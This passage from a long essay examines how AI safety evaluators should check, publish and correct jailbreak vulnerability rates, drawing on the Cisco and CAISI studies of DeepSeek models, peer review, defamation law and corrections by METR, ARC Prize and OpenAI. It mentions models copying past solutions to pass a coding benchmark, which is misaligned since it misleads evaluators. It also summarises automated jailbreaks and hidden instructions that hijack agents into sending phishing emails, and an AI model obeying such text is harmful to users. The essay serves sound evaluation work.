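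| Refutation track | Often | If the critics have the answers | If they have the logs | If they have the code | Months or more | The critics and unpaid reviewers |

The easiest reviewer to arrange is a colleague who didn't work on the test and gains nothing from a striking result. He can ask why Model X had web search and Model Y didn't, or read ten answers and find that the grader misread four. But he may hesitate to embarrass a friend or delay a report that their employer has already announced.

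Reviewers can check part of the code quickly. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit their logs, their models' saved outputs and the script that turns the outputs into a score. When they asked five experienced reviewers to check two such scripts, the short one took about five minutes and the long one 45 minutes to an hour. For a vulnerability rate, the equivalent is a file of verdicts and the program that calculates the percentage. A reviewer might find that the program counts server errors as refusals. But if the grader gave the wrong verdicts, the program will add them up correctly and still produce the wrong rate. This check also won't detect a forged file.

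A rerun by an independent team is the only check in the table that routinely collects new answers, so it can reveal that a result depends on one account or one day. But rerunning the original code may repeat the original mistakes. The journal IEEE Access awards a "Code Reviewed" badge when an author's code runs and produces the outputs described, so a test with a faulty grader could earn the badge. The second team should therefore have people regrade some answers, and use its own account in case the first team's was unusual.

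Failed reruns also need careful interpretation. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a check of 36 papers that STAI-X, a 2026 conference, had accepted but not yet published. An AI agent tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures from the authors' code, and human reviewers approved any complaint before it went to the authors. Of the 133 checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those revealed nothing that the authors needed to explain or repair. Some data are private, for example, and some experiments take too long to repeat. Three of the 48 successful checks did reveal something that the authors needed to explain or repair.

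The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. They eventually closed all 20, though some results were never fully reproduced. The conference refused to publish papers with unresolved issues, which gave authors a strong reason to reply.

Reruns can also be fast. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public contest in which people used AI agents to test claims from ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of them. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the company offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. That is up to $15,000, or about $7 per paper examined, not counting the prizes or the participants'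 time.

An automated judge checked the results, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, and independent teams reached conflicting conclusions on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation of error after discovering that the rerun had compared running times in different units. If one team measures a 30% vulnerability rate for Model X and a second team measures 18%, both should check their versions, settings and graders before anyone decides who was wrong.

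Help from the original authors makes a rerun more likely to succeed. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a researcher who tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, and with 85% when the authors helped. The second team should therefore ask the authors questions but keep a record of the answers, because an author's advice can also lead the team to repeat the author's mistake.

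### Comments and refutations

Anyone can comment on a preprint, so the right expert may find an error within hours, or nobody may look. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a poorly tuned rival. He posted this on Twitter but didn't write a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value one. They also complain that people with more followers tend to win arguments on social media. A company with a large publicity department has a similar advantage over a graduate student who disputes its vulnerability rate.

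Under a proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track, conferences would review criticisms of earlier papers, let the criticised authors take part, and link each accepted criticism to the original paper. Such a track could correct errors that rerunning an experiment would not reveal. For example, repeating the comparison of 392 attempts with one attempt might give almost the same two percentages, but those percentages didn't support the conclusion.

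One objection is that rivals would use the track to attack each other over trivia. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one whose authors claimed to have broken a defence, then found mistakes in their own experiments and revised the claim. Both problems are reasons to review refutations carefully, and both also affect unreviewed criticism on social media.

*MLRC 2026* has since announced an official track for reproducibility studies at the December 2026 NeurIPS conference, with failures to reproduce a result as welcome as confirmations. The NeurIPS call for papers also covers attempts to replicate and stress-test benchmarks. The track is close to the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted, but it mainly covers whether results hold up rather than whether authors drew the right conclusions from them.

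It is also slow, because a study must first pass review at a separate journal, which had to accept it by September 30 for a presentation in December. Doing the study takes time too, so a criticism of a rate published in January might reach the conference after the developer has replaced the model. The criticism could still improve the next test, but it would come too late for most people who had used the rate to choose a product.

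### Should rates for named products wait?

Some people would argue that evaluators should publish rates for named products only after peer review. A company can lose customers over a published rate, and readers who saw the first headline may never see a correction. During review, the evaluator has to answer hostile questions while she can still change the text, and review may also give her some legal protection. On this view, an evaluator who can't wait a few months puts publicity ahead of accuracy.

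Others reply that a correct rate for a model nobody uses is worthless, and the Arizona ranking is a good example. Developers also publish unreviewed rates for their own models on the day of release. If independent evaluators all waited a year for peer review, buyers would have only the developers' figures for much of a model's commercial life.

The case against waiting for peer review is stronger for vulnerability rates than for a study's general claims, mainly because peer review is bad at finding the errors that most often spoil rates. A year's delay would be easier to defend if reviewers spent it reading the models' answers and checking which versions were tested. But anyone who downloaded Llama-3-70B can still run it, so a late result for that model may be useful. General claims, such as the one about obscure topics, lose little value if publication is delayed.

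A sensible compromise is a fast independent rerun before release and formal review afterwards. Suppose an evaluator has tested Models X and Y on 100 prompts each. A second team could regrade 50 random answers from each model and rerun 30 of the prompts on each. At three minutes per answer, reading these 160 answers would take eight hours. Recalculating the percentages might take another hour, and comparing the draft with the logs perhaps half a day. The whole check would take one person about two working days, which fits within the ten that the companies have to reply.

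A two-day check that includes reading 50 random answers would catch the wrong model version, a broken scoring program or a very inaccurate grader. It would probably have exposed the sarcasm problem too, because if one answer in ten is sarcastic, a random 50 will almost certainly include some. Two days is too short to question the whole design of a study, but formal reviewers can do that when the evaluator submits the full paper.

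Somebody has to pay for the two-day check. Two small groups could check each other's work for free, but each would have a reason to go easy on the other. It would be better for the foundation or public body that funds the test to include the check in its budget. The developers of the tested models shouldn't pay for it.

"Independently verified" would be too strong a label for such a check. The evaluator should say what the second team did, for example: "Another group regraded 100 of our 200 answers and reran 30 prompts on each model. The study has not yet been peer reviewed." If the second team's results differ from hers by more than chance can explain, she should hold back the comparison until the two teams find out why, even if that takes longer than ten days.

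## What harm does a wrong rate do, and how much checking does that justify?

How long an evaluator should spend checking a rate depends on the harm that publishing a wrong one would do. Withholding a comparison may spare a developer a false accusation, but it may also leave users unaware of a real danger.

If the published rate is too high, the developer loses customers, some of whom buy a worse product. Others pay for extra protection they don't need. The developer may also tighten its filters and start refusing harmless requests. When the mistake comes out, people have a reason to ignore the evaluator's next warning, which may be correct.

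If a published rate is too low, people take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose Model X gives harmful answers to 30% of forbidden requests, but the published rate is 10%. A school whose pupils send 200 such requests a year expects 20 harmful answers and decides not to buy an extra filter, but its pupils get about 60.

The developer will notice an overstated rate within hours and has staff who can complain, but the school relying on an understated rate will probably never learn that it was wrong. An evaluator who waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about rates that are too high. A ranking can do both kinds of harm at once, since overstating Model X's rate makes Model Y look safer.

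### Fifty prompts and a 100% rate

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning and that anyone could download. On January 31, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania announced that their attack had succeeded on all 50 test prompts.

The evaluators drew 50 prompts at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automated attack on each. A prompt counted as a failure if the attack made the model comply. They set the temperature to zero, used software to detect refusals, and had people verify the successful attacks. The assessment cost less than $50.

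SecurityWeek lists five other models in the comparison, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Capacity reports that the attack succeeded on 26% of prompts for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

With 50 prompts per model, these rates mean 50 failures for R1, 48 for Llama, 18 for Claude and 13 for o1. Chance can't explain the gap between R1 and o1. But Llama resisted only two prompts and R1 none, and if the two models were equally vulnerable, both resisted prompts would belong to the same model about half the time. The test therefore gave no good reason to call R1 less safe than Llama. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* still called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone this kind of test.

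Drawing the prompts at random was a strength of the design, but Singer and colleagues' post doesn't give the number of attempts per prompt, so readers can't tell how persistent an attacker would have to be. The prompts specified the harmful content, and the attack software found ways to elicit it. Gizmodo, however, wrote of 50 "attempts", and Fortune (2025) described 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, as if R1 had fallen for a list of well-known tricks.

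Two of the researchers' own statements went further than their evidence. They wrote that no prompt from "the HarmBench set" had failed to get an affirmative answer, although they had tried only an eighth of the set. Even for prompts like those 50, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 93%. They also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety mechanisms, but they would have had to test the model before and after that training to find out. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into safeguards, as one reader argued in the comments under the post.

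Other readers there pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had done little better than R1, and one asked for the detailed procedure so that others could reproduce the results. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the findings. The researchers noted that their method resembled the one in Cisco's AI Defense product, and they advised businesses to buy outside protection for AI systems. The 100% rate for R1 may still be right, but a company selling such protection has little reason to emphasize that Llama's rate was close to it.

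### The comparison with American models

CAISI published a much larger study on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, most of which tested ability. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

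CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could take over an agent, for example by making it send phishing emails in a simulation. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those based on leading American models. The news release doesn't give the rates behind that ratio. The ratio would be the same if the rates were 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%, but a buyer would treat the two cases very differently.

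The release was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A vulnerability rate can't establish that, because which models count as foreign depends on who is using them. A German company would be relying on foreign AI whether it chose DeepSeek or OpenAI.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's study "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and conflated the risks of using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, with those of running the model on your own computer.

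The objection to private benchmarks is partly right, since CAISI could keep its prompts private and still let an independent group check its work. CAISI did test OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, so Hartford is wrong that it tested no other open models. Still, the study's "U.S. models" came from only two companies. Cisco's 96% rate for Llama 3.1 suggests that the gap between countries might have looked smaller with Meta's models included, although Llama 3.1 was more than a year old by the time of the study.

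Hartford makes uncensored models, so he also has an interest in the argument. But he accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than American models with heavy safety training, and he attributes the difference to lower spending on safety. Cisco and CAISI reached the same broad conclusion about DeepSeek using different attacks and mostly different comparison models. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on which American models DeepSeek's are compared with.

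News coverage overstated both studies' findings. The South China Morning Post's headline, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, applied a finding about one company to Chinese models in general. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the security company Enkrypt AI had claimed earlier in the year that R1 was 11 times as likely to generate harmful content. TechRadar's *US politicians call for further probes into possible DeepSeek security risks* changed this to "11 times more dangerous", but danger also depends on what the answers contain and whether anyone could use them.

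CAISI's later work shows why it was a mistake to generalise from DeepSeek. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported "mixed" results for another Chinese model. The model refused most malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used a published method of getting past its safeguards, and no publicly available attack hijacked it. But it never refused to help build working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

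The methods in the GLM-5.2 assessment would address some of Hartford's complaints. CAISI showed error bars, chose the best hijacking attack for each model on separate development data, and warned that tests through other access routes might give different results. In a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and reported a result that a Commerce Secretary would not have wanted, that the model was cheaper to use than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

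### Did the rates change any decisions?

Politicians used the results. In *Risks to Kansans from DeepSeek* (February 2025), Deal told state legislators that R1 was "more susceptible to jailbreaking" than its American rivals. She also listed censorship, disinformation and surveillance among the risks when she urged Kansas to act against the app. After CAISI published its report, Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025).

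Decisions that depended on a vulnerability rate are much harder to find. When 21 state attorneys general backed LaHood's bill in the Montana Department of Justice's *Support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), they argued about espionage and data collection and cited no rate. They said several foreign governments had already banned DeepSeek from official devices for the same reasons.

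Congress has barred the Defense Department from using or acquiring DeepSeek's systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the ban extends to contractors, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research. The provision identifies banned systems by developer, country and foreign control, so it would cover a DeepSeek model even if the model's vulnerability rate were zero.

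Share prices offer no clear example either. AI chipmaker Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in US stock-market history after R1's release, but that was four days before Cisco published its 100% rate. Stanford HAI attributes the loss to investors' shock at DeepSeek's progress and efficiency.

That figure didn't stop people from using DeepSeek either. NIST reports that downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. They might have risen faster without the bad publicity, and companies rarely announce why they rejected a product. So there is good evidence that people use rates in political arguments, but none in these cases that a rate by itself decided a purchase, a law or a share price. The case for careful checking therefore rests on plausible but undocumented harms.

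Delay also does harm. In August 2025, seven senators asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the threats from Chinese open models (Budd, Cassidy and colleagues, 2025). They wanted the department to evaluate possible security vulnerabilities, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted, Republicans to Commerce Secretary* (2025). A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI had already tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. This is one person's account, and he favours restrictions on Chinese models. If he is right, legislators and buyers spent those months relying on figures from security vendors while the government had its own.

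### What courts decided about product tests

The best-known legal precedents are two cases, one about loudspeakers and one about cars, involving Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*. The central question in both was whether it had acted with "actual malice", which in US law means publishing a statement while knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring serious doubts about it. A public figure has to prove actual malice to win a defamation case.

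In 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker system and wrote that instruments heard through it tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. He didn't believe that the magazine's engineer had misunderstood the phrase, so he concluded that the engineer must have known the statement was false.

The US Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). It held that appeals judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice, and agreed with the appeals court that it didn't in this case. The engineer had described an ambiguous experience inaccurately, but that didn't prove he knew his words were wrong when he chose them. The Court assumed that the actual-malice rule applied to this product review, without deciding whether it always does.

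*Suzuki v. Consumers Union* concerned the Samurai, a small off-road vehicle that *Consumer Reports* rated "Not Acceptable" in 1988 because it tended to tip up. Suzuki had evidence that the Samurai first got through the standard course without tipping. An editor then said he would find someone to roll the car if the testers couldn't. Another employee drove until it tipped, and staff changed the course in a way that made it tip again. Consumers Union said the changes were a legitimate response to a real danger.

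The trial court dismissed the case, but in 2002 a divided panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that it should go to a jury, which could find that Consumers Union had rigged the test. The majority also considered evidence that the organisation needed money, which is relevant to malice but can't prove it alone. The two sides settled in 2004, eight years after Suzuki sued, without a jury deciding what had happened. Consumers Union paid nothing.

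In English law, by contrast, the publisher normally has to prove that a defamatory statement is true. Under the Defamation Act 2013, however, a business can sue only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. The Act also gives a defence to publishers who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

Another section protects statements on scientific or academic matters in a journal if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed their merit before publication. The protection also covers fair and accurate summaries of those statements, but a publisher who acts with malice loses it.

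Contracts can restrict evaluators even when everything they say is true. In the 1980s, Oracle began forbidding customers to publish performance tests without permission, after the researcher David DeWitt published a test in which its database did badly. Other software companies copied the restriction. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, then the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers they couldn't publish reviews without its consent. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many standard contract terms that forbid individual customers to publish reviews or performance assessments.

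### What might follow for AI evaluators

None of these cases involved an AI model, and a court could treat a case about one differently. But an honest grading error looks more like *Bose* than *Suzuki*. If the grader mistook some refusals for compliance and the evaluator didn't know, her rate was wrong but she wasn't lying. If a colleague had shown her the mistake and she published anyway, her legal risk would be much higher.

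Choosing not to check offers only limited legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. Whatever the law says, a mistake does users the same harm whether or not anyone checked for it.

*Suzuki* should also worry AI evaluators because changing a test after the subject passes is normal in red teaming, where testers keep rewording a request until the model complies. This is legitimate if the evaluator discloses it and makes the same effort against every model she compares. Her best evidence of good faith would be a dated plan and a complete log, including the runs in which Model X refused.

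Security vendors and rival developers may have less legal protection than Consumers Union had. US courts generally give advertising less protection than other speech, and a competitor can sue over false advertising without proving actual malice. A vendor that puts a vulnerability rate in a sales brochure should therefore check it at least as carefully as a newspaper would.

CAISI is in the opposite position, since US law generally doesn't allow libel suits against the federal government. It is the evaluator politicians are most likely to quote, and it is among the hardest to sue. A rate that is too low flatters the developer, so it is unlikely to lead anyone to sue any evaluator for defamation. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the law to determine how much checking she owes to users.

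In Britain, the protection for journals may not cover an evaluator's conference paper, because the Act doesn't mention conference proceedings, and it wouldn't cover a press release that claimed more than the article.

Terms of use can be a more immediate problem than defamation. A safeguard test may breach terms that forbid users to get around safeguards, and the developer can close the account halfway through the test. The evaluator should read the terms before she starts and save her results as she goes.

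### When another check is worth it

An evaluator should check more when she makes a stronger claim or when a mistake would do more harm, and less when waiting would hurt people. In symbols, another check is worth making if

p × d × H > C + D,

where p is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d the chance that the check would find it, H the harm of publishing the error, C the cost of the check, and D the harm caused by the delay. Nobody can measure all of these, and some of the harms are injuries that have no obvious price. The formula is still useful for seeing which way each consideration pushes.

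Stronger claims are more likely to contain an error because more things have to be right. Suppose each requirement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. A claim with two requirements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, a claim with five has about 23%, and a claim with ten has about 40%. "Model X wrote this answer, and it is dangerous" has roughly two requirements. A rate also requires suitable prompts, an accurate grader and a large enough sample. A ranking requires all of that for each model, plus equal test conditions.

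Suppose a two-day check costs $2,000, finds half of all serious errors, and delays publication without causing other harm. If a ranking has a 40% chance of containing a serious error that would do $100,000 of damage, the check prevents an average of $20,000 of damage. If a report of one minor failure has a 10% chance of containing an error that would do $5,000 of damage, the same check prevents an average of only $250, and ten minutes of a colleague's time would make more sense.

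### A bomb recipe, a rate and a ranking

If Model X has given an evaluator what looks like a workable recipe for a bomb, she should tell the developer even before she is certain, because delay risks serious harm and a false alarm would take up only an afternoon of an engineer's time. Before she tells the public, she should have someone competent read the recipe and confirm which version of the model wrote it.

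A rate for one model needs more checking, and the evaluator should consider which direction of error would hurt people most. If she is about to report that a chatbot for children fails on only 2% of requests about self-harm, the worst mistake would be to have missed real failures, so she should spend most of her checking time on the answers the grader passed. If she is about to report that a small company's model fails on 80%, she should look especially hard at the answers the grader flagged. In either case, she needs a sample of both kinds of answer.

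A ranking of competing models has the most ways to go wrong, and its errors help one company and hurt another. It can usually wait, since a two-week delay will harm few people. The evaluator should have a second team check it, and leave the ranking out if the order depends on a few disputed answers or on a gap that chance could explain.

A study can contain all of these claims, and the evaluator can publish the urgent ones first. If she finds the bomb recipe while preparing the ranking, she can publish a warning this week and still check the ranking thoroughly before publishing it next month.

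Cisco could have divided its claims in the same way. The claim that its attack got R1 to comply on all 50 prompts needed little more than a careful reading of the answers. The claim that R1 was less robust than o1 was safe, at least for this attack, because the gap was so large. To rank R1 below Llama, Cisco needed more prompts, and to blame DeepSeek's training methods, it needed a different experiment. The first two claims were useful within days of R1's release, and the others could have waited.

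### Who can afford to be careful?

Some critics would say that strict checking duties favour rich companies. A large developer can hire ten people to look for flaws in a report that two graduate students wrote, then use any step the students skipped to discredit the whole study or threaten them with a lawsuit. A case that lasted eight years, as Suzuki's did, would ruin most small groups even if they won. Many would publish nothing to avoid that risk, and users would lose their warnings.

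The danger is real and is a good reason to treat these duties as professional standards rather than new grounds for lawsuits. *Bose* allows for honest mistakes, and evaluators need that protection. A developer who finds that an evaluator skipped a step should have to show that the omission could have changed the result.

The duties also depend on what an evaluator claims, so a small group can reduce them by claiming less. Cisco spent under $50 on its test, which suggests that running a test can cost less than checking it. A foundation that wants more independent testing could do more good by paying for legal insurance and second checks than by paying for more test prompts.

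The other complaint is that developers don't meet the same standard. They publish flattering figures about their own models on launch day, often without any outside check, and choose which tests to report. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to one that was eight months old. Those benchmarks tested ability, but a company can also choose which safeguard results to report, or report none. CAISI notes that Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2.

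This is unfair, and developers should follow the same rule. In fact, they should do more checking for the same claim, because they have the logs, the staff and early access to the model. An understated rate from a developer also does the kind of harm that is hardest to detect, since it reassures users and gives no other company a reason to complain. Readers should trust an unchecked rate from a developer no more than one from a campaign group.

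An independent evaluator isn't entitled to publish a rate she has reason to doubt just because the developers' standards are low. If Model X's developer claims 2% and she hastily publishes 40%, a buyer has two unreliable numbers and no way to choose between them. The buyer would have good reason to ask the developer for evidence for its 2% if she had checked her 40% and shown how.

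## What must an evaluator do when a published rate proves wrong?

Even with careful checking, some wrong rates will still be published. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts once to each of two models, publishes vulnerability rates of 30% for Model X and 25% for Model Y, and calls Model X more vulnerable. Two weeks later, Model X's developer writes that the evaluator's grader counts some refusals as failures, and encloses four examples.

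### From complaint to correction

She should reply within a day or two and put a dated note at the top of her report. The note should describe the complaint and give a date by which she expects to finish checking it. She shouldn't take a side in the note, because she doesn't yet know whether the developer is right.

Academic journals call such a note an expression of concern. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to settle, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A developer may replace a chatbot within that time, so an evaluator should warn readers much sooner than a journal would.

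Before anyone changes or reruns the code, the evaluator should make a read-only copy of the logs. Programmers who find a bug tend to fix it and run the program again, which can overwrite the verdicts that show what went wrong.

Next she has to find out which results the fault affects. All four examples come from Model X because its developer chose them, but the same grader marked Model Y. When she searches both sets of answers, she finds that it wrongly flagged ten refusals from Model X and three from Model Y. What she has to redo depends on where the fault occurred:

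| Fault | What she has to redo | Possible if the model is gone? |
|---|---|---|
| The program added up the verdicts wrongly | The calculation | Yes |
| The grader misjudged answers | The grading | Yes, if she saved the answers |
| Some prompts asked for nothing forbidden | The calculation, without those prompts | Yes, if she saved a verdict for each prompt |
| The report names the wrong version | The label, and any comparison that depends on it | Yes, if the logs show the version |
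| One model had web search and the other didn't | The whole test | No |

If an evaluator can correct the result using saved answers, she should do so even if both models are still available. New answers would differ by chance and might come from an updated model, so she couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the grader. If she needs new answers, she should collect them from both models over the same few days.

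She then publishes the old and new figures together, with the cause:

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 20% |
| Model Y | 25% | 22% |
| Conclusion | Model X is more vulnerable | The test can't show which is more vulnerable |
| Cause | | The grader counted refusals that offered safer alternatives as failures |

The order has reversed, but with only 100 prompts per model, chance could explain both the original five-point gap and the new two-point gap. She should therefore admit that she couldn't have justified a ranking even if the grader had been right.

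The evaluator should send the correction to both developers and to anyone who repeated the original figures, including those who run databases. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from another organisation's analysis, so a mistake in that analysis will also appear in the database until someone updates it. If the evaluator announced the original rates in a press release, she should announce the correction in one too.

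The old report should stay online. Scholastica, which makes software for journals, describes a practice based on COPE's policy in which the journal leaves the original article in place, adds a visible notice to it, and links the article and the correction to each other. An evaluator can do the same with a banner reading "Superseded on 24 March" and a link to the new version. If she deletes the report instead, a bank that bought Model Y because of it can't find out what was wrong with the evidence.

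### Correct it or withdraw it?

COPE published the third version of its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. COPE has long held that a journal should correct an article if the main findings are still reliable, and retract it if they aren't. An honest mistake can be serious enough for a retraction, which is meant to protect readers rather than punish the author.

A correction is enough if the evaluator can replace the wrong rate with a sound one and the conclusion it was published to support still holds. Otherwise, she should withdraw the result. She can decide this separately for each claim in a report, so in the example she corrects the two rates and withdraws the ranking. If Model X also gave her a usable bomb recipe and an expert confirmed it, that finding stands even if she has to withdraw every percentage.

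Correcting a rate from 30% to 29% makes no difference to most readers, but it may matter to a buyer whose limit is 29%, and it takes only a few minutes. The evaluator should correct a known error even if the new figure falls within the old confidence interval, because the interval only accounts for chance.

COPE also stresses that the journal's editor decides whether to retract a paper. An evaluator who publishes on her own website has no editor, so she has to judge her own mistake with her reputation at stake. She could name someone outside the project in advance, such as the second evaluator who checked her work, to decide whether a disputed result should stay.

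### Three changes to capability results

In 2026, three organisations publicly revised capability results they had published for AI models. None of these results were vulnerability rates, and three examples can't show how often either kind is wrong.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, on which the model should succeed half the time. METR (2026) models a model's chance of success on a task as

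1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made them all slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

METR also publishes the length of task on which a model should succeed 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A curve that is too flat has too small a β, which generally made the 80% figures too short. For the strongest models, the same mistake had therefore overstated one published number and understated the other. An evaluator who checks only her headline number could miss errors in the others.

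On the day of the fix, METR added one line about a "regularization mistake" to the list of updates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. METR didn't give the size of the mistake in that line. On March 20, it published a full explanation with a chart of the old and new values for every model, so the old figures stayed visible. METR doesn't say who found the mistake. It also listed the correction in its *Progress Report* (2026), alongside its new research.

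After finding one mistake, METR checked whether other choices in its analysis could distort the results. Some reasonable alternatives changed the figures more than the mistake had. For example, leaving out public tasks cut the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. METR published the alternatives but kept its official method, which was sensible because it had already seen each one's results.

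ARC Prize changed its scoring rules rather than fixing a miscalculation. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of puzzle games without instructions, and it scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems ARC Prize found after people had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games. The scoring compared each model with the second-best person on each level, who might have been lucky. It also capped the score for each level at 100%, so a player who did very well on most levels couldn't make up for a bad one. ARC Prize switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115%.

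The March version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gave the top score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, it was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models failed at nearly everything, so we can infer little about their abilities from the change of leader. But a headline naming the leading company would have needed changing after the revision.

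ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to April 14. It also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, so a developer whose score on those games changed can't be sure the scoring was the reason. In its announcement, ARC Prize described a marginal rise of 0.5 percentage points for people and AI. It didn't give any model's old and new scores, so readers couldn't tell from the announcement that the leader had changed.

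The preprint site keeps earlier versions of papers, so readers who know where to look can still find the old figures. But the April version still has March 27 on its first page, and ARC Prize (2026) gave yet another figure, 0.26%, in its launch post. A table of old and new scores for each model would have prevented most of the confusion.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended switching to a newer coding test, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It retracted that advice in July, after its own audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

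SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, in which a model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of these tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of all 731. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

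Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the instructions didn't mention, and others accepted incomplete programs. These faults could make a score too low or too high, and nobody can correct it from the percentage alone. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Such a model could have passed anywhere from 73% of the sound tasks, if it passed all 200 broken ones, to 100%, if all its failures were on broken ones. Anyone with the model's result for each task could drop the broken tasks and recalculate the score in minutes.

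OpenAI announced the retraction and gave its reasons. It also repeated the old pass rates, so they stayed visible next to the evidence against them. But it could withdraw only its own recommendation, because another company, Scale AI, had released the test. Such a fault can spread to other organizations that use the test. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had chosen it for its public dashboard as a clearer signal of coding ability, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test over a separate problem, after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

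### When the logs are too thin

Suppose the evaluator saved the grader's verdicts on Model X but not the answers. The developer's four examples look like refusals, but the evaluator can't regrade the other 96 answers.

She can ask the developer for its copies of all 100 conversations, including the ones it hasn't disputed. If the tested version is still available, she can also collect new answers, have people label them, and estimate how often the grader errs. She could then correct the original rate, but she should call the result an estimate, since the grader may have made different mistakes on the lost answers.

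If neither is possible, evaluators can use journals' approach as a guide. Retraction Watch reports that COPE recommends an expression of concern when doubts are "substantial and credible" but there isn't enough information to choose between a correction and a retraction. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, recommends COPE's guidance for older articles whose original data may no longer exist.

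An expression of concern shouldn't become permanent, however. The evaluator was responsible for keeping the logs, so the developer shouldn't be left with a doubtful rate because she lost them. If she can't determine by an announced date whether the rate was right, she should withdraw it and explain that she can't confirm it, but that this doesn't mean it was wrong.

Developers might use this rule to get rid of embarrassing results by raising doubts about anything the evaluator can't recheck. She should therefore require specific evidence of a fault, such as the four misgraded refusals, and not accept a general denial like "We don't recognise these findings." Missing logs don't prove an error, but readers should trust a rate less if nobody can check it.

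### When the model is gone

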